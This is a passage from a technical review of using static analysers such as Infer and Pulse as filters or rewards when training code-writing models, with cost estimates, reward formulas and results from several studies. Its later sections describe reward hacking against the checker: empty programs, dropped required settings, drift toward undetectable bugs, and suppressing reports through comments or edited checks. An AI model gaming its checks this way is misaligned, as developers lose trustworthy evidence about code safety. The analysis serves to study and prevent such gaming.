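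The choice of baseline can hide bugs. If developers compare a generated function with the human version it replaces, and both contain the same bug, that bug won't appear as a new report. This would have been common in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, where 33 of GPT-3.5's 86 compiled attempts at functions with a history of bugs reproduced the known bug, as did 28 of GPT-4o's 84. A corrected version of the function is a better baseline. Omitting the function from the baseline is riskier, because Pulse then treats it as unknown, which can add or remove reports in its callers.

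New reports count wherever they appear in the project. In OpenNDS, a program that manages access to public networks, a generated function freed a client's record without freeing one of its fields. Pulse reported the leak at the end of a different, human-written procedure. Developers who counted only reports inside the generated function would have missed the leak.

SILC can trace such a report to its source. In Pulse's description of memory, it records whether existing or generated code last used each piece successfully. When an error occurs, SILC uses these records to determine which code is responsible. It attributed the OpenNDS leak to the generated function and produced a wrapper that frees the leaked field.

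A training loop usually doesn't need this extra logic. If only the generated function differs from the baseline, developers can attribute every new report to it. This wrongly blames the function when the existing code violates its contract with it, for instance by passing a null pointer that the task description rules out. Developers can find such tasks through SILC's notes or a manual check, then repair or remove them.

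### Recording failures

An absence of reports can also mean that the analysis failed. By default, Infer gives up on a procedure after 120 seconds, and with the option `--keep-going` it continues after errors that would otherwise stop it. Developers should therefore record one of five outcomes for each sample:

- The sample did not compile.
- Infer crashed or ran out of time.
- Infer finished but skipped part of the sample.
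- Infer finished and made new reports.
- Infer finished and made no new reports.

A run is clean only if the analyser finishes and reports no bugs. If developers treated a timeout as clean, a model could earn full reward by writing code too complicated to analyse. Timeouts also depend on how busy the computer is, so the same sample may finish on one run and time out on the next. Repeating the timed-out runs on an idle machine would show which timeouts come from the code.

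### What it costs

The time per sample depends mainly on how much surrounding code Infer has to build and analyse:

| Setting | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse-X on OpenSSL 1.0.1h, 8,658 procedures | 4 CPU minutes, or 0.028 seconds per procedure | Analysis |
| Pulse-X on OpenSSL 3.0.0, 22,979 procedures | 16 CPU minutes, or 0.042 seconds per procedure | Analysis |
| SILC on its quickest project, 25,100 lines | 2.4 seconds per generated function | Analysis of the whole project, and a wrapper if needed |
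| SILC on GPAC, 690,000 lines | About 12 minutes per generated function | The same |
| Infer in code review at Facebook | A target of 15 to 20 minutes per code change | Checkout, build, and analysis of the old and new versions |

Suppose a training step produces 1,024 samples with five procedures each. At 0.042 seconds per procedure, the analysis takes

$$1{,}024 \times 5 \times 0.042 \approx 215 \text{ CPU seconds},$$

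or about nine seconds on a 24-core machine like the one Le and colleagues used, if the work divides evenly. Developers can run a separate copy of Infer on each core, so limiting each copy to one job need not slow the whole batch.

For such small programs, compiling the code and starting Infer may take longer than the analysis. If these steps took one second per sample, they would add 1,024 CPU seconds, nearly five times as much as the analysis uses. Developers could reduce this by analysing many samples in one run, but they would have to give every procedure a distinct name, or Infer might use the summary of one sample's procedure when analysing another sample. A shorter time limit would also help, since analysing a single procedure for the full 120 seconds takes more than half as long as analysing all the others.

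Whole projects take much longer to analyse than short tasks. At GPAC's rate, 1,024 samples would take more than eight days on the desktop computer that Lin and colleagues used. Incremental analysis should shorten this greatly, unless many procedures depend on the new one. Facebook's 15 to 20 minutes is a poor guide to how long short tasks take, because much of that time may go to fetching and building a very large app.

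### Three objections to static analysers as rewards

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* argues for a learned reward model over static analysers because the analysers cover too few types of bug and run too slowly, and many need code that compiles. The paper's system, SecCoderX, trains models to write secure code in five languages.

The objection about coverage applies fully to Infer. SecCoderX's training tasks span 24 categories of vulnerability, while Pulse's memory checks cover only a handful of errors. One of its five training languages is JavaScript, for which Infer's manual lists no build command. Infer could not replace a general security reward, though it could contribute a separate score for memory errors in C. The learned model covers more categories but makes many mistakes. On average over four benchmarks, it found 81 percent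 of the vulnerable samples, but only 59 percent of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Each prompt also named the type of vulnerability to look for, which is help that Infer would not get.

Speed is a weaker objection. In the paper's chart of running time against accuracy, the static analysers are slower and less accurate than the learned model on comparable hardware. The paper discusses CodeQL, Coverity and SonarQube, and singles out CodeQL as slow because it often has to run several rules on each piece of code. Infer may not be among the tools in the chart, so the comparison does not show how fast Infer would be. SecCoderX samples ten programs per prompt, with a batch size of 256. If that means 256 prompts, a batch contains 2,560 programs. Assuming five procedures per program, analysing a batch at Pulse-X's rate would take about 540 CPU seconds, or 22 seconds on 24 cores, plus compilation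 and start-up. That seems practical for short programs, but analysing a project the size of GPAC from scratch for every sample would not be.

Infer needs code that compiles, and how much extra work this takes depends on the training loop. A loop that runs tests already has to compile every sample, so developers have done most of the work before they add Infer. SecCoderX runs no tests. It trains on 24,000 tasks that a language model wrote, many of them requests for a single function, and someone would have to supply headers, stubs and callers for each one. For tasks like these, a learned model is much easier to use than Infer.

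## Using the reports as a filter or a reward

Developers can use Infer's reports on code samples to train a model by discarding the samples that draw reports, subtracting points for each report, combining the reports with test results, or giving a model a report as text and asking for a repair. The harm from a false alarm or a missed bug depends on which method they use.

No published reinforcement learning run appears to have used Infer or Pulse as its reward. The evidence comes from runs with other analysers, mostly on Python, and from tools that use Infer to select or guide repairs.

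### Discarding flagged samples

A filter keeps a sample only if the analyser finishes and makes no reports. The model then learns to imitate the samples that remain. Let $p$ be the share of samples with a bug of any kind, $r$ the share of buggy samples that the analyser flags, and $f$ the share of bug-free samples that it flags by mistake. The filter keeps a share

$$K = (1-p)(1-f) + p(1-r)$$

of all samples, and the share of kept samples with a bug is $p(1-r)/K$.

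Suppose a model writes 1,000 samples. The analyser flags 80 percent of the samples with bugs it can detect, none of those with bugs it cannot detect, and 5 percent of the bug-free ones:

| Samples | Written | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| A bug of a detectable kind | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A bug of an undetectable kind | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |

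One pass of the filter keeps 88 percent of the samples and cuts the buggy share from 20 to 13.6 percent. Bugs the analyser cannot detect rise from half of all bugs to five sixths, and each further round of selection would favour them again. Even if the analyser caught every bug it is able to detect, the buggy share would still be 11.6 percent.

False alarms do less damage in a filter than in reinforcement learning. A third of the discarded programs are sound, but the model only loses them as examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a false alarm also pushes the model away from the sound program. The loss is more serious if false alarms are concentrated in one kind of code. Pulse raises many of its false alarms after calls to unknown functions, so a filter could leave too few examples of programs that use libraries. A filter also favours tasks that involve little memory management, because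 their samples rarely trigger reports. Developers can counter this by keeping the same number of samples for every task.

Researchers at Meta have used Infer as a filter, though to choose a model's output rather than to train it. Mutasim, Synnaeve and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Static Analysis for Bug Repair*, repaired resource leaks in Java, in which a program opens a file or connection and fails to close it. Their system works as follows:

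1. Infer translates the faulty program into its intermediate language, and a routine without any learned component inserts the missing instructions to close the resource.
2. A language model with 312 million parameters translates the repaired version back into Java, several times over.
3. The filter discards every translation that does not compile or that draws an Infer warning.
4. If several remain, the system picks the one whose intermediate code is closest to the repaired version.

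The team tested this on 843 programs submitted to programming exercises. With one translation per program, the system proposed a fix for 56.8 percent of the programs, and 97.3 percent of those fixes passed the exercise's unit tests. With 100 translations, it proposed a fix for 68.3 percent, of which 96.7 percent passed. Mutasim and colleagues suspect that the pass rate fell slightly because the added fixes were for harder programs, which needed repeated attempts. More attempts also give a wrong translation more chances to get past the filter. The unit tests check that the program still works but seldom detect leaks, so the only evidence that a leak is gone is that Infer no longer reports it.

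### A penalty for each report

A filter treats a program with one doubtful warning like a program with ten serious ones. A penalty can distinguish between them. If a program draws $n_t$ reports of type $t$, and developers assign that type a weight $w_t$, the total penalty is

$$W = \sum_t w_t\, n_t.$$

The weights should reflect both how likely a report is to be true and how much harm the bug would do. On the older version of OpenSSL, developers had fixed all the null dereferences that Pulse-X reported but only half of the leaks, which would justify a lower weight for leaks. Reports with a common cause should count only once, since one misunderstood allocation function can produce dozens of them.

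Using $-W$ as the reward has the drawback that one program with a great many reports can dominate its group. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Maxime Robeyns and Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol avoid this with a score that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+W}.$$

The weights run from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical flaw. A single finding of weight 1 halves the score, from 1 to 0.5, while a tenth such finding lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09. The model therefore gains much more from removing the last finding than from removing one of ten. A single false alarm of weight 1 also halves the score of a sound program.

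The full reward also includes a format score $F$, for presenting the code properly, and the share $T$ of unit tests that the program passes:

$$R = 0.2F + 0.3T + 0.5Q.$$

Under these weights, a well-formatted program that fails every test but has no findings gets a higher reward (0.70) than one that passes every test but has a single medium-severity finding with weight 2.5 (0.64).

Despite this, two of the three models did at least as well on tests as models trained without the quality score. On new problems, the results were:

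| Model | Quality score, trained without $Q$ | Quality score, trained with $Q$ | Tests passed, trained without $Q$ | Tests passed, trained with $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality rose without any loss of correctness, but OLMo, the smallest model, passed more than a quarter fewer tests. To check for reward hacking, they showed people 159 pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen without saying which was which. The judges preferred the version trained for quality in 78.6 percent of pairs. This is good evidence that the code improved in ways a reader can see. In one published pair, the preferred code drops an unused import and declares the types of its inputs. A reader comparing two snippets would be much less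 likely to notice a leak that occurs only when an earlier allocation fails.

The static-check reward that Ouyang and colleagues tested is also a graded score. They ran Pylint, a checker for Python, and divided its overall score, which ranges from 0 to 10, by 10. Pylint's score combines likely errors, such as undefined names, with style and complexity problems, so a model can raise it without fixing anything that would make a program fail.

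This reward improved the HumanEval scores of every model except Qwen2.5-Coder. All four models improved on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems. Qwen's MBPP score rose from 0.825 to 0.862. The gains were mostly small, and every run used the same random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The effect also seems to depend on task difficulty. With the Pylint reward, Qwen's HumanEval score didn't change when it trained on easy problems and fell only when it trained on medium and hard ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a tidy program is more likely to be wrong on harder problems.

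Not running the generated programs saved up to half the training time, but only for models that write code from left to right. The two diffusion models, which fill in a whole program over a fixed number of steps, trained about as fast with either reward. Infer would save less time than Pylint because it requires a build for every sample.

### Combining reports with tests

Penalizing reports does not reward a model for solving the task. Developers can add the test results to the reward, or count the reports only when the tests pass.

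Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, averaged the two signals. Their system, REAL, gives a program a quality score $C$ of 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise. With $T$ as the share of unit tests passed, the reward is

$$R = \alpha C + (1-\alpha)T,$$

where $\alpha$ is one half for a plain average. A program that cannot run gets −1, so broken code always scores below code that runs and fails. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO.

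For security, they wrote their own analyser, which mainly traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. One of their benchmarks, SafeSQL, asks for database queries that an attacker cannot alter by typing commands into an input field. Another, SecCodePLT+, covers 17 categories of weakness. For the largest model, with seven billion parameters, the share of tasks on which the code passed each check was:

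| Reward used in training | SecCodePLT+: tests | Analyser | Both | SafeSQL: tests | Analyser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Analyser only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Average of both | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on tests alone made the SafeSQL code much less secure. The analyser accepted 75 of the 85 test programs before training and only five afterwards. Tests reward any query that returns the right rows, including one that an attacker can exploit. The drop is the strongest evidence so far that an analyser can add something useful to training that already rewards passing tests.

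The high scores in the "Analyser" columns for models trained on the analyser are weaker evidence, because the same analyser supplied both the reward and the grade. They show that the models learned to satisfy the analyser, not necessarily that their code is secure. In a comparison that partly avoids this problem, Yao and colleagues trained a model with unit tests designed to expose insecure code instead of the analyser. On SecCodePLT+, that model passed 63 percent of the ordinary functional tasks, against 76 percent for the one trained with the analyser.

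They designed their analyser to catch as many weaknesses as possible, even if it raised some false alarms. They found CodeQL, which is designed for precision, surprisingly ineffective on the same tasks. Pulse also prioritises precision, so a model trained against it would have more ways to write bugs that go undetected than one trained against their analyser.

A weakness of the average is that it gives 0.5 both to a program that passes every test but draws a report and to one that draws no report but fails every test. In early experiments with the analyser's score alone, the model learned to submit empty programs or only comments. Adding the tests stops this from being the best strategy, but an empty program that runs still earns 0.5.

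A gate removes those half marks by multiplying the scores. In its strict form, the reward is $R = TC$. A softer form, $R = T(1 - \lambda(1-C))$, takes off only a fraction $\lambda$ when a program draws a report:

| Program | Average | Strict gate | Soft gate, $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, no reports | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes all tests, draws a report | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fails all tests, no reports | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
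| Fails all tests, draws a report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masud and colleagues describe a similar gate in Posterior-GRPO, a system that rewards a model's reasoning only if the resulting code runs successfully. The disadvantage of such a gate is that the analyser contributes nothing on hard tasks, where no attempt passes any test.

With GRPO, the soft gate limits the damage from false alarms only in groups where some attempts pass the tests and others fail. Suppose four attempts pass cleanly, one passes but draws a report, and three fail. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the flagged program has an advantage of +0.24, so the update still favours it, though less than the clean ones. If all eight attempts pass and one draws a report, its advantage is −2.65, the same as with no tests at all. It would be −2.65 for any positive $\lambda$, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the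 penalty. Such groups become more common as the model gets better at passing tests. Developers who want a small penalty to stay small can leave out the division.

In groups where every attempt gets the same verdict, the analyser has no effect. *SecureCodeRL*, by Suryansh Sijwali and Suman Saha of Pennsylvania State University, shows how easily this can happen. Its reward is

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}},$$

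where $R_{\text{sec}}$ falls when Bandit reports a risky pattern. $R_{\text{func}}$ gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing something, and the rest in proportion to the tests passed. The evaluation used 20 tasks for each model, and Bandit had no complaints about any of the programs. The security score was therefore 1 throughout and could not distinguish one model from another.

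In a benchmark that Sijwali and Saha ran before training, three models wrote programs that were 96.3 to 99.7 percent free of findings. The model with the cleanest programs did worst on the tests, passing only 1.3 percent of tasks. If 4 percent of samples draw a report, independently of each other, about 28 percent of groups of eight contain at least one. If 0.6 percent do, which is about the rate of null dereferences that Mahmud and colleagues found in AI-written competition programs, under 5 percent of groups contain one. Developers who train with Pulse therefore need tasks that require a lot of manual memory management. Robeyns and Aitchison similarly found standard Python benchmarks too simple to reveal differences in quality, so they had a language model write 200 new problems.

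Adding a static check to a test reward does not always help. Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen once with the sum of format, syntax and test rewards, and once with Pylint added to the sum. Adding Pylint lowered the HumanEval score from 0.884 to 0.872. It also lowered the score on a stricter version of HumanEval from 0.823 to 0.805, and on a stricter version of MBPP from 0.738 to 0.712. Scores on ordinary MBPP and LiveCodeBench hardly changed. Pylint worked better as a separate stage, when the model had to score 0.8 on format, then syntax, then Pylint before training on tests. That model did slightly better on both versions of MBPP than one trained without the Pylint stage, and equally well on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Using Pulse before tests might also work better, because its reports become rarer as the model improves and a growing share of them are false alarms.

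### Correcting for known error rates

Another way to handle the analyser's mistakes is to measure how often it makes them and adjust the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, describes a checker by two rates: how often it accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. Subtracting both from 1 gives a number $J$, which measures how much signal survives. For an analyser, the rates are $1-r$ and $f$, so

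$$J = 1 - (1-r) - f = r - f.$$

Let the verdict $v$ be 1 for a clean sample and 0 for a flagged one. A sound program gets an average verdict of $1-f$ and a buggy program gets $1-r$, so the gap between them is $J$ where a perfect analyser would give a gap of 1. This formula restores the full gap on average:

$$\hat v = \frac{v - (1-r)}{r-f}.$$

In the filter example, the analyser flags 40 percent of buggy samples and 5 percent of sound ones, so $J = 0.35$. Samples with a clean verdict get a reward of 1.14 and flagged samples get −1.71, so sound programs average 1 and buggy programs average 0.

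With GRPO, this correction changes nothing if the analyser is the only source of reward. Subtracting the group's average cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling. The correction matters when developers add the verdict to a test score, because it nearly triples both the difference between a clean and a flagged program and the effect of each false alarm. A developer who doubts the analyser may prefer a biased reward with a low weight to an unbiased one with a high weight.

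$J$ is more useful as a test of whether to train at all. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) advises developers to estimate it early. If $J$ is positive, noise mostly slows learning, but if it is zero or negative, further training achieves nothing or makes the model worse. The study also found that, for the same $J$, accepting bad answers often does more damage than rejecting good ones. Pulse is more likely to accept bad code than to reject good code. Infer found only about 2 percent of the known vulnerabilities in mature C and C++ programs. On bugs like those, $J$ is positive only if the analyser flags fewer than 2 percent of sound programs.

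A single value of $J$ can also hide a serious failure on one kind of bug. In the filter example, $J$ is 0.75 for detectable bugs but −0.05 for undetectable ones, because the analyser never flags those and flags 5 percent of sound programs. The correction gives buggy programs the right average reward overall, but the wrong average for each kind. A program with an undetectable bug earns 1.14 on average, more than a sound program.

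Developers cannot work out the missing rates from the verdicts they see during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that these verdicts are in general not enough to detect the bad answers a checker accepts. They add feedback from audits, in which someone establishes whether a sample of the answers is correct. Their correction lowers the probability of accepted errors and raises that of correct answers, if it is strong enough to outweigh the original reward. In their experiments, which included one with a language model, auditing only some of the answers was enough for both effects. For a code model, an audit would have to use something other than the analyser, such as a sanitizer or a careful reader.

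### Reports as text for repair

A reward reduces each report to a number, which discards the line, bug type and trace. Developers can instead show the report to a model and ask for a corrected program. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues did this with Infer in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024). They translated 100 short Python tasks into C and had four open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, write solutions. They ran Pulse, InferBO (an array checker) and a set of syntax rules on every program that compiled.

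Infer found no issues in 87 to 96 percent of the programs, depending on the model, while only 46 to 65 percent were free of correctness problems. Given Infer's reports, the best model fixed 39 of 44 issues (89 percent). Given failed tests, the best model completely repaired 96 of 155 incorrect programs (62 percent). A report that names a missing `free` is evidently easier to act on than a wrong output. The models were very poor at detecting such issues without help, which suggests that the reports gave them information they lacked.

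The programs were small and the models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. Lunghi and colleagues gave models feedback from Python analysers and found that fewer reports did not necessarily mean safer code.

*InferFix* (2023) applied a similar idea to Java and C#, using a language model trained to repair bugs. It covers null dereferences, resource leaks and thread-safety violations, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The paper proposes running it during code review, so that developers would see a suggested fix next to each report.

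Developers can also use repairs as training data by keeping each repaired program that compiles, passes the tests and draws no reports, then training the model to write it directly from the task. This recovers samples that a filter would discard. If 89 percent of the real bugs among the 120 flagged samples were repairable, the filter example would regain about 71 programs, plus the 40 sound ones if the model did not break them while trying to fix nonexistent bugs. The training set would then have about 991 programs, 12.1 percent of them buggy. The 100 undetectable bugs would all remain because the analysis does not report them.

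### Searching for patches with Pulse

The closest thing to a published experiment in optimising code against Pulse is *EffFix* (Zhang, Costea and colleagues, 2025), which does not involve a language model. EffFix searches for patches to leaks and null dereferences in C and uses Pulse to score them. It builds each patch from a grammar, a set of rules such as "a patch may be an `if` statement" or "a condition may compare a pointer with null". Every rule has a probability, and EffFix raises the probabilities of rules that appear in promising patches.

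An example from OpenSSL shows how the scoring works:

```c
param = OPENSSL_malloc(sizeof(VERIFY_PARAM));
if (!param) return NULL;                 /* the patch */
memset(param, 0, sizeof(VERIFY_PARAM));
```

Without the added line, `memset` writes through a null pointer when the allocation fails. A patch that begins `if (false)` has no effect on the failing path, so it earns no reward. Another patch follows the first allocation with a call to `app_malloc`, which stops the program if memory runs out. This removes the null dereference but leaks the first block whenever that first allocation succeeds. The patch earns a partial reward because it shows one way to remove the bug. The patch above changes only the failing path and adds no new bug, so it earns the full reward.

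To make these distinctions, EffFix compares Pulse's summaries of the procedure before and after the patch, which contain far more than the list of reports. Zhang, Costea and colleagues (2023), in *Patch Space Exploration using Static Analysis Feedback*, an earlier account of the tool, describe the update. Each rule collects tokens, from one for a partial success to three for a full one, and a rule with $w_i$ tokens gets the probability

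$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

among the alternatives at that point in the grammar. EffFix keeps separate probabilities for finding the right path and for having the right effect on memory, so a patch can earn credit for either. A reward for a language model could use summaries in the same way, to give partial credit where a count of reports shows no change.

The 2025 study tested EffFix on 33 bugs in programs that included OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, with 20 minutes for each. The team compared the patches with the developers' own fixes where these existed and otherwise inspected them by hand:

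| Type of bug | Bugs | Bugs with a patch that satisfied Pulse | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| Null dereference | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 28 | 19 |

For nine of the 28 bugs, EffFix found patches that passed Pulse's check, but none was correct. A single patch chosen at random would probably be wrong more often, because a bug counts as solved if any of its patches is correct, and EffFix found an average of 38 passing patches per bug. Many of these were equivalent, but they still fell into about five groups with different effects on memory.

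Optimising against Pulse still helped. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the learning and left all rules equally likely, the average number of patches that satisfied Pulse fell from 38 to 17.5. On Snort, a network intrusion detector, EffFix found correct patches for four of eight bugs with learning and for none without it. In this small search, optimising against Pulse produced more correct patches, but also more incorrect ones that satisfied Pulse.

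One of the OpenSSL bugs gave unreliable results for a different reason. Some patches added so many possible states to the procedure that Pulse reached its limit and dropped some of them. Pulse could then stop reporting the null dereference even if the patch had not fixed it.

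## What a model learns when it is optimised against the checker

EffFix only adjusted the probabilities in a small grammar, yet for nine of 28 bugs every patch it found that satisfied Pulse was wrong. Reinforcement learning can change anything about the code a model writes, and any change that lowers the number of reports becomes more common, whether or not it removes a bug.

### Four ways to lose a report

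Training against an analyser can have four outcomes, and a single run can produce several of them at once:

| Outcome | What changes | Real bugs | Does the program still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug removal | The model stops writing bugs that the analyser detects | Fall | Yes |
| Degenerate output | The model writes less code, or avoids operations that draw reports | Fall, because less code is left | Often not |
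| Drift | More of the model's bugs are ones the analyser cannot see | Stay level or rise | Usually |
| Interference | The checking run changes, while the code stays as it was | Unchanged | Unaffected |

Everything except real bug removal counts as gaming.

The most extreme degenerate output is an empty program, which Yao and colleagues saw as soon as they trained on an analyser's score alone. In milder cases, the model leaves out something the task needs because the analyser tends to flag it. Lunghi and colleagues found this even in models that had not been trained against an analyser. Their benchmark required web servers to accept connections from any network address, which one Semgrep rule flags as a risk. When the models received that alert, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to prioritise the task. Removing it typically makes the server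 unreachable, so attacks on it also fail and the program can look more secure.

A model can drift towards bugs that the analyser misses without any intent to game the analyser or any information about it. If the model writes two buggy versions of a procedure and the analyser flags only one, training makes the other more likely. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025) gives an example of how similar such versions can be. A CodeQL rule about checking web addresses catches two insecure programs, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one. Training a model to pass that rule would move it away from the secure program and towards the two insecure ones that the rule misses.

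A model that only submits text to an analyser on another machine has few ways to interfere with the check, though it can still add comments that hide Infer's reports. An agent that can edit files where the check runs has many more.

### Selection over many rounds

The filter example from the previous section shows how drift can build up. It began with 800 sound programs, 100 with detectable bugs and 100 with undetectable ones, and the analyser flagged 5 percent of the sound programs and 80 percent of those with detectable bugs. Developers now repeat the process. They train the model on the programs that survive, and it then writes each kind of program in its new proportion. After $n$ rounds, the three kinds are in the ratio

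$$800 \times 0.95^n \;:\; 100 \times 0.2^n \;:\; 100 \times s^n,$$

where $s$ is the share of programs with undetectable bugs that pass each round. If these programs never draw a report, $s = 1$. But the analyser could also raise false alarms about them, for reasons unrelated to their real bugs. If it does so as often as for sound code, $s = 0.95$. The share of programs with any bug is then:

| Rounds | No false alarms on code with undetectable bugs | As many false alarms as on sound code |
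|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 17.3% | 11.1% |
| 14 | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In the middle column, two rounds remove nearly all the detectable bugs. After that, almost all the programs the filter discards are sound, so the buggy share climbs. By round 14 it is higher than at the start, and the analyser can detect almost none of the remaining bugs. This decline doesn't show in the analyser's reports, where the share of programs that pass rises from 88 percent at the start to 95 percent after two rounds and 96 percent after 14. Moya and colleagues call this combination the signature of reward hacking: the average reward rises because accepted errors become more common, while performance on the real task declines.

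In the right-hand column, the filter discards sound programs and programs with invisible bugs at the same rate, so their ratio stays at eight to one. The ratio would also hold if the analyser raised no false alarms. A blind spot alone therefore limits the improvement without making the code worse. The buggy share rises only when the analyser raises false alarms more often on sound code than on code whose bugs it misses.

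Training against Pulse may or may not favour code with bugs that Pulse misses. Unknown functions cause both missed bugs and false alarms, so code with missed bugs may also trigger false alarms. But a program can avoid a false alarm by omitting a library call it needs, such as one that validates its input. That omission is a bug, and Pulse has no rule to detect it.

The rise in the buggy share also depends on how the model generalises. The example assumes that the analyser keeps flagging 5 percent of the model's sound code. If the model learned exactly which sound programs to avoid, the false alarms would stop after one round and the buggy share would settle at about 11.6 percent. The model would then write a narrower range of sound code. It might, for instance, stop using a library that triggers false alarms.

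### A penalty for straying from the original model

Developers can limit drift by subtracting a penalty that grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best possible model under the combined objective writes programs of kind $k$ with a probability proportional to

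$$p_k\, e^{r_k/\beta},$$

where $p_k$ is the original share of that kind and $r_k$ is its average reward. Suppose a program earns 1 if it draws no report and 0 otherwise. In the example where programs with undetectable bugs never draw reports, the average rewards are 0.95 for sound programs, 0.2 for those with detectable bugs and 1 for those with undetectable bugs. However long training continues, the shares settle here:

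| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Detectable bugs | Undetectable bugs | All buggy programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | Under 0.01% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 0.05 | Practically none | 25.4% | 25.4% |

A strong penalty leaves many detectable bugs in place, while a weak one allows more undetectable bugs. Among these four values, 0.3 gives the fewest bugs. Developers could not discover this from the reports, because a weaker penalty always produces fewer of them, so they would need another way to count bugs.

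### Two security benchmarks that disagree

Since no published run has used Pulse as a reward, the closest evidence on trained models comes from security research. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Tianyi Wu and colleagues compared the safety of code produced with their system, SecCoderX, and with two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder. The two benchmarks they used gave opposite results for the earlier methods.

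*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) had a model write code for tasks that invite vulnerabilities, then asked it to fix each program that a static analyser flagged. It then trained the model to prefer the fixed versions that drew no reports over the flagged ones. This is a single round of training on prepared pairs of programs, so it gives the model less opportunity to learn to exploit the analyser's gaps than thousands of reinforcement learning updates would.

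One of the two benchmarks also grades with a static analyser. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) describes an Insecure Code Detector that scans each program for known insecure practices. On a hand-labelled sample of AI-written code, 96 percent of its reports were correct, and it found 79 percent of the insecure programs. Xu and colleagues took their analyser from CyberSecEval and related work, so ProSec learned from essentially the same kind of analyser output that CyberSecEval later used to grade it.

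The other benchmark, CWEval, runs the code. Each of its 119 tasks has ordinary tests and a security test, which feeds the program an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. For out-of-bounds accesses in C, the benchmark compiles the program with a sanitizer and checks whether the sanitizer reports an error.

For CodeLlama-7B, the results were:

| Training | CyberSecEval: safe | CyberSecEval: functionality | CWEval: safe | CWEval: functionality | CWEval: both |
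|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| ProSec | 77.0% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 27.4% | 13.6% |
| SafeCoder | 79.1% | 25.9% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 15.6% |
| SecCoderX | 73.6% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 44.9% | 18.1% |

Functionality on CWEval is the average share of tests passed. CyberSecEval has no tests, so a language model grades functionality instead. The last column counts a program's functionality score only if the program is safe.

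ProSec raised the safety rate by 12.5 points on the benchmark scored by a static detector, but lowered it by 7.5 points on the benchmark that tested the code. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to write insecure code that the detector misses. The two benchmarks disagreed in the same way for two Qwen models.

Another possible explanation is that the trained models simply wrote more broken code. Peng and colleagues, who built CWEval, explain that its security tests still check the program's output, so a program that returns the wrong answer can fail as insecure even if nobody could exploit it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study that uses CWEval, instead says a program fails the security test only when it behaves insecurely under attack. ProSec cut functionality on CWEval by about a third, which could account for the drop in safety.

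SafeCoder supports this explanation because it shows the same pattern but did not use CyberSecEval's detector. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced SafeCoder, took human-written fixes from GitHub and used CodeQL to confirm that each removed a vulnerability. If ProSec's results came only from gaps particular to CyberSecEval's detector, SafeCoder should have done better on CWEval. However, CodeQL and CyberSecEval's detector may share some gaps, so the comparison does not rule out drift.

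Dividing CWEval's last column by functionality gives a rough estimate of how much of the working code was secure. For CodeLlama, this was 45 percent before training, 50 percent after ProSec and 43 percent after SafeCoder. For the two Qwen models, the estimate fell by about three points after ProSec, and by 10 and 16 points after SafeCoder. Most of ProSec's decline on CWEval therefore came from lost functionality, while SafeCoder also made the Qwen models' working code less secure.

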